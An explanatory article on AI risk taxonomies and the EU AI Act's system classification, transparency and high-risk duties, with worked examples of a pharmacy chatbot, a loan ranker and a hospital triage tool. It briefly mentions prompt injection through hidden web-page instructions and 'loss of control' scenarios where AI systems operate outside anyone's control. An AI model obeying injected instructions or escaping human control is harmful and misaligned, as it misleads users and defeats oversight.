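# How AI Standards and Laws Classify Safety Risks, and What They Require of Developers

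## What a risk taxonomy is and when it binds a developer

An AI risk taxonomy sorts the ways artificial intelligence can cause harm into named classes, such as fraud, faulty output or job loss. Legislators write taxonomies into statutes, standards bodies build technical standards around them, and researchers publish them to organize their field. How much a taxonomy matters to a developer depends on the consequences attached to each class. Under the European Union's AI Act, a system in one class is illegal, while a system in another may need only a notice telling people that they are dealing with a machine. NIST, the US standards agency, attaches no penalties to the classes in its risk framework.

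Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected 74 of these schemes in *The AI Risk Repository*, a database they keep up to date, and extracted 1,725 entries. They then compared each scheme with their own list of 24 kinds of risk. The schemes covered 8 on average, with a range of 1 to 20. Some gaps are hard to see because schemes use the same word for different risks. "Privacy" can mean that a model leaks personal data from its training set, or that a government uses AI to watch people. A developer who has dealt with privacy under one scheme may have done nothing about it in the sense another scheme uses.

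### Risk, hazard, harm, category and grade

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about its products. A customer who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether he can also take ibuprofen for a sore back, and the chatbot's answer is yes. Taking both drugs raises the chance of serious bleeding, and a week later he is in hospital for it.

If a patient bleeds because a language model gave a confident wrong answer about drug interactions, the bleeding is the harm. A hazard is a potential source of harm, in this case the model that produces such answers. Risk is the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The AI Act defines risk in substantially this way (European Commission, *Article 3*), and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses practically the same definition. The report's glossary departs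 from common engineering usage by defining a hazard as an event or activity that could cause harm. Under that definition, the hazard is the wrong answer, and the flaw in the model is an earlier cause. European and ISO standards describe the steps from hazard to harm in more detail.

Likelihood is easy to misjudge from test results. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. That figure is the rate of bad answers, most of which injure nobody. To estimate the risk of injury, the pharmacy also has to estimate how often customers act on bad answers and how often doing so harms them. In an invented example, the chatbot takes 10,000 drug questions a year and gets 1% of them dangerously wrong. One in ten customers who get a wrong answer acts on it, and one in twenty of those is seriously harmed. Each year, that makes 100 dangerous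 answers and 10 people who act on them, which leads to an average of one serious injury every two years.

A risk category is the kind of risk, for instance "false information", and a risk grade is how serious it is, for instance "high". Either can change without the other. If the pharmacy routes every question about prescription medicines to a human pharmacist, the grade may drop from high to low, but the category stays the same. The risk that remains is called the residual risk. Many taxonomies have categories but no grades. For example, Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their database does not capture how likely or severe any of its entries are.

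Legal grades usually apply to a type of system rather than to a particular problem. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, an academic article, lists the Act's four tiers as unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. *Risk levels*, from Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), puts customer service chatbots among the applications that face minimal rules or none. So the pharmacy's engineers could reasonably grade the warfarin problem as severe while the system that causes it ranks near the bottom of the legal scale. Neither grade is wrong, because one rates the severity of a problem and the other classifies a type of system, but people who keep a record with only one column for "risk level" will sooner or later mix them up.

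### Five ways of sorting

Schemes disagree about categories mainly because they sort by different things. The warfarin answer lands somewhere else under each.

| What the scheme sorts by | Deciding question | Where the warfarin answer lands |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | Where did the fault arise? | In the model, after release |
| Intent | Did anyone mean harm? | Accident |
| Who is harmed | Who or what suffers? | One person's health |
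| Use of the system | What is the system for? | Customer service |
| Capability of the model | How powerful is the underlying model? | Probably nowhere |

Sorting by source involves a lot of judgement, even though it looks the most objective of the five methods. Slattery and colleagues code each risk by the entity that caused it (human or AI), by intent, and by timing (before or after deployment). The warfarin answer would be coded as AI, unintentional and post-deployment. But if the developer trained the model on out-of-date drug leaflets, the cause could equally be a human decision before release. They coded the entity as "Other" for 21% of the risks, because it was unclear or because the risk arose from people and AI together. China's AI Safety Governance Framework also sorts largely by source, with separate classes for risks inherent in the technology, risks from its application, and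 the knock-on effects of that application.

The same bad advice can fall into a different category depending on intent. If an attacker had hidden instructions in a web page that the chatbot reads (prompt injection), the advice would count as an attack. If the pharmacy had built the chatbot only to track orders, a customer who asked it about warfarin would be using it outside its intended purpose, but without meaning any harm. The AI Act calls this "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that departs from the intended purpose but results from predictable human behaviour. Many researchers use "misuse" only for deliberate harm. If a safety document includes the line "we assessed misuse", it can therefore mean that the developer assessed only deliberate harm, or that it also assessed cases like this customer's.

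The AI Act defines a "serious incident" by who or what is harmed. The term covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of the legal duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The warfarin patient's case falls under harm to health. If the chatbot made this error far more often in Turkish than in German, it would also harm Turkish speakers as a group, and the event would also be classified as discrimination.

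In lists of harms, a single failure often fits several categories. In the taxonomy by Slattery and colleagues, the warfarin answer fits "false or misleading information", "overreliance and unsafe use" (whose description mentions medical emergencies) and "lack of capability or robustness". These categories belong to three of the taxonomy's seven domains. The overlap may be intentional, but Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether independent users would assign the same risk to the same category. Until someone does, a comparison of two companies' incident counts by category deserves little trust.

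The AI Act bases its rules for systems on their use. A system's intended purpose is whatever the provider specifies in the instructions, technical documentation, and promotional or sales material. If a chatbot's supplier starts advertising it as a tool for checking drug interactions, its legal class may change even though the code is the same.

The underlying model falls under a separate test. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A general-purpose model is one that can perform many different tasks and be built into many systems. One product can thus face two classifications, often with a different company responsible for each. The capability rules do little to address the warfarin answer, because they target what a model can do,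 such as help with a weapon, and the chatbot's problem was an ability it lacked.

### Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks

The division that developers will meet most often outside the statutes comes from the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of its advisory panel. The second edition, of February 2026, covers general-purpose AI and has three categories:

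- **Malicious use**: criminal use of AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- **Malfunctions**: reliability problems and loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control.
- **Systemic risks**: effects of wide deployment on labour markets and on human autonomy.

Bengio and colleagues treat harmful medical answers as a reliability problem, along with invented precedents in legal briefs. That puts a wrong answer about ibuprofen in the same category as an AI system that escapes human control. In both cases the system departs from what its developer or user intended, but the pairing shows that a risk's category reveals little about its grade.

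In 2019, most analysts divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division missed many risks. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, when a person abuses the technology or a system goes wrong, but some harms involve neither. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables pressed governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation. On one prominent reading, this helped cause the war, although the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called for a "structural perspective" to identify such cases.

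They also applied this perspective to accidents, rather than treating it as a third category. Their example was the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, which would be classified as an accident but had a commercial cause. Early commentary blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that jerky stops would make the vehicle look bad when the project's future was in doubt. The pharmacy could repeat this mistake on a small scale if it removed the handover to a human pharmacist to speed up the chats.

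Later schemes did make structural risk a separate category. Arda (2024), in *Taxonomy to Regulation*, describes a scheme from early 2024 that ties misalignment to a model's training, misuse to its deployment, and systemic risk to its spread through society. Arda objects that risks do not arise in that order. Bengio and colleagues avoid this problem by making no claim about sequence, and they state that their categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

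The three categories correspond roughly to misuse, system failure and societal harm. Misuse is broader than malicious use because it includes well-meaning customers who use a chatbot unsuited to their purpose. System failure includes bias, and societal harm includes environmental damage, but the 2026 edition omits both because it covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition covered them, along with privacy and copyright. A developer who used the 2026 edition as a checklist would miss matters that legislators regulate heavily.

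"Systemic risk" means something different in EU law than in the international report by Bengio and colleagues. In EU law, it is a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm that can spread at scale. The international report classifies companion apps that leave some of their millions of users lonelier as a systemic risk, even if the apps run on a mediocre model. Under the EU definition, a mediocre model cannot create a systemic risk. A frontier model that helps a novice make a pathogen is a systemic risk in EU law, but the report classifies it as malicious use.

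### Degrees of legal force

Four groups of bodies write most of the relevant documents. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards committees, draft the standards that support the AI Act. NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, publishes frameworks but cannot issue fines. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, produces the country's AI Safety Governance Framework and many of the detailed standards under it. ISO and IEC, international organisations whose members are national standards bodies, write AI standards through a joint subcommittee.

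A statute such as the AI Act binds by itself, but each part binds only from the date it applies. According to the European Parliament briefing, the 2026 amendments moved the start date of the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 where the AI is part of a product already covered by EU safety law.

A harmonised standard is voluntary. The European Commission requests it, CEN and CENELEC write it, and the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider who follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must assume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A provider who doesn't follow it must show that the system meets those requirements. The presumption starts only when the standard is cited in the Journal, so following a draft doesn't provide it.

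Developers have few standards to follow so far. The Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline of April 2025 and then a second one in August. The first standard, on quality management systems for organisations that provide AI, appeared in October 2026, while the others were still in development. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It instead points developers to a Code of Practice, which it presents as comparable to a harmonised standard, but following the Code gives no presumption of conformity.

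Chinese national standards with the prefix GB/T are formally recommendations. But when a regulator checks services against one before allowing their public release, the standard works much like a rule.

NIST's framework is entirely voluntary, and so is most AI risk management worldwide, as Bengio and colleagues observe. A certification standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 is also voluntary, but an outside auditor can check a company against it and issue a certificate. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI. It does not establish that a particular chatbot answers questions about warfarin safely, and it carries no presumption of conformity under the AI Act. Other texts share only the vocabulary of regulation. For example, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) discusses misuse and malfunction much as a regulator would,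 but it is a research agenda and expressly "not a policy document".

A voluntary list can still come to bind a developer, for example when a legislature refers to it or a regulator adopts it in daily practice. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in effect since January 2026, gives a company a defence if it finds its own violation through internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or a similar recognised framework. Following a framework remains optional, but a company that follows none gives up that defence. In China, providers of many public generative AI services must file with the authorities, whose reviewers work from TC260's documents. A change to those documents therefore matters to a provider almost as much as a change in the law.

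The remaining way to bind a developer is by contract, which requires no public authority. A hospital group that buys the pharmacy's chatbot can require the supplier to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, or to record its risks under NIST's headings, and to pay damages if it fails to do so. The supplier may then have far more obligations to its customer than to any regulator, for a product that the German agency counts among those with few or no rules.

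## Classifying an AI system under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, the provider, rather than an authority, classifies an AI system before release. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A pharmacy's chatbot, for example, ranks as low risk because its provider sells it for customer service. Market surveillance authorities can check the classification. The deployer, meaning the organisation or person using the system professionally, relies on that classification and has duties of its own.

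The provider works through six questions:

| Question | Provision | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system? | Article 3(1) | Go on. If no, the Act does not apply |
| Does the Act ban the practice? | Article 5 | Stop: nobody may sell or use it for this in the EU |
| Is it a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs outside assessment? | Article 6(1), Annex I | High-risk |
| Does its purpose appear on the list of sensitive uses? | Article 6(2), Annex III | High-risk, unless the exemption applies |
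| Does it perform only a minor task within that use? | Article 6(3) | Exempt, but the provider must document and register it |
| Do people interact with it directly, or does it generate content, read emotions or sort people by biometric data? | Article 50 | Transparency duties |

The last question applies regardless of the earlier answers. A high-risk system that chats with customers needs both the high-risk measures and the transparency measures. The Act is usually drawn as a four-layer pyramid, which obscures this overlap.

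A hypothetical software company sells two products to a consumer lender. The ranker uses a model trained on past loans to order applicants by how likely they are to repay. The converter turns scanned application forms into text. Both are AI systems under the Act because they infer from their input how to generate an output. A spreadsheet that adds up points under rules written by the lender's staff also makes automated decisions, but it falls outside the Act because it doesn't infer how to generate its output.

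Classification depends largely on the intended purpose as the provider states it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents a system as suitable for nearly everything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses. For example, ruling out credit decisions in the terms of service does not exclude that use if the sales slides show a bank ranking borrowers with the system.

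A lender can also become the provider under Article 25 if it changes a general chatbot's intended purpose by using it to rank loan applicants. The provider's duties then pass to the lender, and the chatbot's original maker must supply documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

### Banned practices

The European Commission counts nine banned practices. Eight have been illegal since February 2025:

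- harmful manipulation
- exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
- untargeted scraping of facial images
- emotion recognition at work and in education
- biometric categorisation to deduce protected traits
- real-time biometric identification by police in public places

Several of these prohibitions have exceptions. For instance, emotion recognition at work is legal for medical or safety reasons, but then counts as high-risk. The ranker is not prohibited as long as it uses only income and payment history. If the lender added applicants' social media posts, it would have to check carefully whether the ban on social scoring applies.

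The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added the ninth ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material and systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent.

The ban most obviously targets apps sold for "nudifying" photographs. A provider also breaks it if its system's design makes such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The legislators mention data cleaning, refusal training, output filters and abuse detection as safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make such material, so an accidental output is not a breach.

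This is a new kind of rule for companies that offer general image generators, because weak safeguards alone can put an all-purpose product in the banned class. Elsewhere in the Act, a system's class depends mostly on its purpose, and the class then determines which safeguards the provider needs. Safeguards are meant to match the state of the art, but the regulation sets no acceptable failure rate, so a provider would be wise to keep records of its attempts to break its own filters. It should take legal advice before testing for child abuse material, because such testing is lawful only where national law provides a defence.

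### High-risk products

An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it meets two conditions. It must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment.

The 2026 amendments narrowed this route. A safety component is now one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency, performance or quality control, with no bearing on safety, does not qualify. In a lift, software that detects a hand between the doors would be a safety component, but software that learns traffic patterns to shorten waiting times normally would not. The exclusion does not apply if failure would endanger people or property, so the maker of the waiting-time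 software still has to establish that a fault could not, for example, move the cabin with its doors open.

Legislators also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where little of the Act applies directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by August 2028. Companies that make AI-guided industrial robots will still face rules on AI, but under that regulation.

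### High-risk uses

Neither loan product is a safety component, so the provider checks Annex III. It covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area, only the listed uses count as high-risk. For example, an AI system that prices life or health insurance for individuals is high-risk, but one that prices their car insurance is not.

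Credit comes under point 5(b), which covers systems for evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons or establishing their credit score. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission accepts that a score may take the form of a number, a ranking or a label. The ranker is therefore high-risk. It would fall outside point 5(b) if the company sold it for any of these purposes instead:

- **Company lending.** The system assesses only companies, from their accounts.
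- **Fraud detection.** Catching fraud is the main purpose, even if the lender later uses the output in a credit assessment.
- **Pricing.** The system sets interest rates from a score produced elsewhere. A product that does both jobs in one process is high-risk.
- **Non-essential credit.** The system handles only holiday loans or premium credit cards, for example. The provider has to demonstrate this to the authority.

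Some of these distinctions will be hard to defend. The treatment of pricing looks generous, because a 40% interest rate can exclude a borrower as surely as a refusal. The draft's treatment of sole traders is also awkward. It counts them as natural persons even in their business dealings, but in one of its examples, a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business falls outside the rule if it uses only business data. If a self-employed plumber has one bank account, it may be impossible to separate business data from personal data.

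Adding a human reviewer does not change the ranker's high-risk classification. The Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, and human oversight is already one of the requirements for high-risk systems.

### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
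- It improves the result of a completed human activity, for example by polishing a finished text.
- It detects patterns or deviations in past decisions, such as a teacher's grading, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing files.

A system that profiles people, as the ranker does, can never use the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including their economic situation and reliability.

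The converter probably performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission's closest example is a system for visa files that turns scanned documents into text, sorts them into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates. It could be exempt as long as it does not rank or hide documents, label any as more useful, or suggest next steps. The same reasoning applies to loan forms. The converter would lose the exemption if an update made it highlight "weak" applications.

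The converter could also lose its exemption without any change to its code. Suppose the company sells the two products as a package, and the converter's text goes straight into the ranker. The Commission treats linked components as one system if their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision, and that whole system is then high-risk. A procedural component stays exempt only if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to outputs that have such an influence. If the converter misreads a monthly income of €3,100 as €8,100, a loan officer comparing the text with the scan will probably notice, but the ranker will move the applicant up the list. On a strict reading of the draft, the converter in this package is part of a high-risk system, and the safest course is to cover it in the ranker's documentation.

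Some of the Commission's examples are hard to reconcile. A tool that flags benefit applications for a fraud check is high-risk, even though a human case handler investigates. A tool that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits is exempt if the official reviews the relevant information in the reports. But a summary that leaves out a diagnosis can also determine the outcome of a case, and the provider cannot make the official open the full report.

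Before release, a provider that relies on the exemption must record the system's purpose, the listed use it falls under, the condition it meets, and why it does not profile anyone. It must also register the system in an EU database, though the 2026 amendments shortened the form. The converter's provider might argue that its product falls outside point 5(b) and so needs neither the record nor the registration. However, the Commission treats software that translates benefit applications as within the listed use but exempt, so registering is the cautious choice. Authorities can fine a provider that misclassifies a system to escape the high-risk rules.

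### Transparency duties

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission published guidelines on it on 20 July (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). Providers must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way. Providers whose generators were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to add the marking.

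Deployers must tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them. They must also disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

Neither loan product triggers these duties, because applicants never interact with the ranker and the converter only reproduces what is on the page. An assistant that chats with applicants and explains the form would need a notice, but it would not be high-risk as long as it played no part in the credit assessment.

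The Act places almost no duties on providers and deployers of systems that meet none of the tests. They must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but since the 2026 amendments they do not have to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

### Duties for a high-risk system

From December 2027, the ranker's provider must meet the requirements below. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the Act's text with the changes marked.

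| Requirement | What it means for the ranker |
|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life |
| Data (Article 10) | Check that the data are relevant and representative, and look for bias. Records of past loans, for instance, leave out everyone the lender refused |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Describe the design and tests before release, and keep the file up to date |
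| Logs (Article 12) | Record events automatically, so that someone can trace how a ranking came about |
| Instructions (Article 13) | Tell the lender how accurate the ranking is and where it is likely to fail |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Enable a loan officer to understand, ignore or override the ranking |
| Accuracy and security (Article 15) | Keep performance consistent, and protect the system against errors and attacks |
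| Provider's organisation (Articles 16 and 17) | Run a quality management system with written procedures and clear responsibilities |

A provider may need to know applicants' ethnicity to check for bias against an ethnic group, but data protection law restricts the use of such data. Article 4a, added in 2026, permits its use for this purpose under strict safeguards if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The permission also covers deployers and systems that are not high-risk.

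Before release, the provider carries out a conformity assessment. For the ranker, as for most uses in Annex III, this is an internal check, so no outsider normally inspects credit, hiring or education systems before they reach the market. Some biometric systems need an assessment by an outside body, and regulated products follow the procedure in their own safety law. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the system.

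After release, the provider monitors the system's performance under a written plan and reports serious incidents to the authorities. The provider must generally report within 15 days of learning of an incident, but within 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

The lender, as deployer, must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the ranker, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also ensure that any input data it controls are relevant, and tell applicants that it uses the ranker. Before first use, it must assess the ranker's effect on fundamental rights. Article 27 applies this duty mainly to public bodies and companies providing public services, but also covers credit scoring and life and health insurance. A rejected applicant can ask the lender to explain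 the ranker's role in the decision.

The Commission puts the added cost for certain high-risk systems at €23,850 to €40,400 each, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*. Fines go much higher:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Banned practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Most other duties, including deployers' | €15 million or 3% |
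| Incorrect or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |

The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. A company with a turnover of €2 billion that failed to meet its obligations for high-risk systems could face a fine of up to €60 million. If the ranker's provider is a small company with a turnover of €4 million, its maximum fine is €120,000, and the estimated cost of compliance is between a fifth and a third of that. The 2026 amendments extended the lower limit to somewhat larger companies ("small mid-caps"), except for fines over banned practices.

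### The delay of 2026

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The added bans, and marking for older content generators |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for products in Annex I |

Sources differ on when the legislators adopted the amendment. A European Parliament briefing gives 29 May 2026. The regulation's text lists Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June, and EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, dates the signature to 8 July. The Official Journal published the amendment on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

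The high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market on their start date only if its design changes significantly after that date. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit by then can keep selling identical ones without meeting these duties. A ranker released in November 2027 and never redesigned could stay outside the high-risk regime permanently, unless it was intended for public authorities, in which case it must comply by August 2030. The draft guidelines of May 2026 still give the old cut-off of 2 August 2026. Credit models need regular retraining, but the amendment does not specify whether retraining alone counts as a significant change.

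In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gained time. She argues that the Act overregulates and sets excessive requirements for high-risk systems, and that the amendments did not fix this.

The legislators had more practical reasons for not keeping the August 2026 date. Technical standards, national authorities and arrangements for assessing conformity were all late, and the legislators concluded that keeping the date would have raised costs by more than it was worth.

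Raposo's word "cosmetic" is largely right for the uses in Annex III. The ranker's provider has 16 more months to comply, but the eight areas, the four conditions for exemption and most of the duties stayed the same. The legislators justified a delay without addressing whether the duties are excessive. For product makers, "cosmetic" goes too far, since the new definition of a safety component and the transfer of machinery change which rules they follow. The delay may also be too short. The legislators chose fixed dates, so the duties will start in December 2027 even if the missing standards are not ready.

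### How often companies cannot tell

The best-known figures on how many AI systems are high-risk date from 2023, when appliedAI, a Munich initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, tried to classify 106 business systems under the draft Act. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, but could not classify the other 40%, so the true high-risk share of the sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The unclear cases were mainly in critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety.

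The sample did not represent the whole market, and the study predates both the final wording of the exemption and the new definition of a safety component. It is therefore better evidence of how unclear the draft was than of how many companies are unsure today. Some of the doubt has surely gone, but the exemption also raised new questions, such as whether a tool profiles people and whether a component is separable.

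The European Commission's guidelines on high-risk classification were due by 2 February 2026 (Bollard, King and colleagues, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, 2026), but the Commission did not publish a draft until 19 May. The part on Annex III alone runs to more than 140 pages. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy.

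The guidelines will not be legally binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Secure Privacy expects market surveillance authorities to use them as a starting point, so a provider that departs from them needs to document its reasons well. Anyone relying on the draft should note which version they used and recheck the examples when the final text appears.

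### South Korea's high-impact uses

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also classifies systems by use. A system is "high-impact" if it operates in a listed field and may significantly affect or endanger life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The fields include energy, drinking water, healthcare, transport, hiring and loan screening, so the ranker would probably qualify under this law too.

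The consequences are milder under the Korean act than in the EU, with no list of banned practices and no CE-style conformity procedure. Companies offering high-impact AI must tell users about it in advance, manage its risks, provide for human oversight, keep records and, as far as is technically possible, explain its results. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government announced that it would not impose fines for at least a year.

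A company unsure how the EU AI Act classifies its system can ask the Commission's AI Act Service Desk or a market surveillance authority, but it remains responsible for the classification. In South Korea, a company can ask the science ministry to confirm whether its system is high-impact.

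## Finding and accepting risks under European and ISO standards

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify its risks, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but it gives no detailed method for judging this. CEN and CENELEC are writing one, numbered prEN 18228, where "pr" marks a draft. The current version, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is a 71-page document from May 2026. According to its cover, the text can change without notice and must not be referred to as a European Standard.

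The method comes from product safety, where engineers have long used it for machines and medical devices. Suppose a company sells a triage tool to hospital emergency departments. A nurse enters a patient's symptoms and vital signs, and the tool marks the patient "urgent" or "can wait". Emergency triage is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, so the tool is high-risk.

### From hazard to harm

The company first writes down the tool's intended purpose, which in this example is to help nurses sort adult patients by urgency. Then it considers reasonably foreseeable misuse. The draft adds a note to the Act's definition that such misuse can be intentional or unintentional. Misuse therefore includes a nurse using the tool for a child and a patient exaggerating his pain to be seen sooner. It can also result from interaction with other AI systems, such as dictation software that turns "chest pain"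 into "back pain".

Next, the company looks for hazards and traces how each one could hurt somebody. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, the catalogue page where the draft is on sale, includes most of the definitions behind this chain:

| Link | Meaning | In the triage tool |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The training data contained few heart attacks without chest pain |
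| Risk scenario | The course of events between the hazard and the hazardous situation | A woman arrives with nausea and jaw pain, the tool marks her "can wait", and a busy nurse agrees |
| Hazardous situation | A circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard | She sits in the waiting room with an untreated heart attack |
| Harm | Damage to people's health, or interference with their fundamental rights | Lasting damage to her heart |

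The risk scenario in the draft corresponds to the "sequence of events" in ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. Annex A of the draft gives examples that follow the same four steps.

The chain is useful because each link is a place to intervene. More training cases would reduce the hazard, a prompt to ask about jaw pain would interrupt the scenario, and rechecking waiting patients would shorten the hazardous situation. These measures all affect the estimate because the draft counts exposure and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm as part of the harm's probability.

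The draft counts damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure as harm only if it can injure people or interfere with their rights. The Act's definition of a serious incident has no such condition, so if AI that controls a water network floods an empty warehouse, the provider may have to report an incident that the draft never required it to analyse. Adding property and the environment to the draft's list of harms would close that gap with little effort.

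### Deciding what is acceptable

The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for accepting risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels. Managers adopt a policy for setting the criteria, and the provider then needs criteria for each residual risk and separate criteria for all residual risks together. The provider should set these criteria before it sees the results, because a provider that already knows its tool injures two patients a year will be tempted to set the limit at two.

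The figures in this example are invented. The triage tool handles 10,000 cases a year, of which 500 are truly urgent. It marks 4% of the urgent patients "can wait", or 20 a year. One in ten of those 20 suffers a serious injury because of the delay. The company uses four severity classes (minor, moderate, serious and fatal) and accepts at most one serious injury per 20,000 cases, or 0.5 a year.

With two expected injuries a year, the tool fails. The company therefore has a nurse re-examine every patient with abnormal vital signs who is still waiting after 20 minutes. This catches 80% of the misses in time.

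| Per year | Tool alone | With the re-check |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients marked "can wait" | 20 | 20 |
| Misses that nobody catches in time | 20 | 4 |
| Expected serious injuries | 2 | 0.4 |
| Company's limit | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The residual risk now narrowly meets the criterion, but it would fail again if nurses caught fewer than 75% of the misses. If the 80% came from a test with 100 missed cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%, and at 71% the tool would still injure 0.58 patients a year. Live use yields only 20 misses a year, so the company would need five years to collect another 100. It will have to rely on past or simulated cases, in which nurses may be more alert than on a real weekend night shift.

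The company should also be able to explain why it chose a re-check and couldn't improve the model instead. Article 9 puts better design first, then protective measures, then information and training for deployers, and the draft has its own hierarchy of controls. A re-check also depends on the hospital, which may drop it when short of staff.

The provider then evaluates the overall residual risk, which is the risk remaining from all hazards combined. If the tool had five hazards, each with 0.4 expected injuries a year, each would pass on its own, but the expected total would be two injuries a year. After release, the provider collects and reviews information from use. If hospitals reported 30 misses a year instead of 20, the expected injuries would rise to 0.6, and the provider would have to act.

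The weakness is that the provider sets its own limit. A competitor that accepted five serious injuries a year could follow every step of the process and sell the same tool without any re-check. The draft restricts this choice somewhat. The criteria must be objective, Annex D covers the evidence for them, and the provider must consider the state of the art, meaning generally accepted good practice rather than the latest research. For a triage tool, a natural benchmark is how often experienced nurses miss urgent patients without the tool.

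In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) wanted such a standard to include clear requirements on processes and outcomes, and tests with suitable metrics and thresholds, but accepted that it need not prescribe measures for every system. No single number could suit triage, hiring and credit scoring, so a standard for all sectors can defensibly leave the level open. Anyone checking a provider's file should therefore start with who set the criteria, when, and on what evidence.

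### Fundamental rights in a product safety method

Product safety engineers normally deal with injuries. The draft extends their method to fundamental rights by counting interference with a right as a harm, which works better for some rights than for others.

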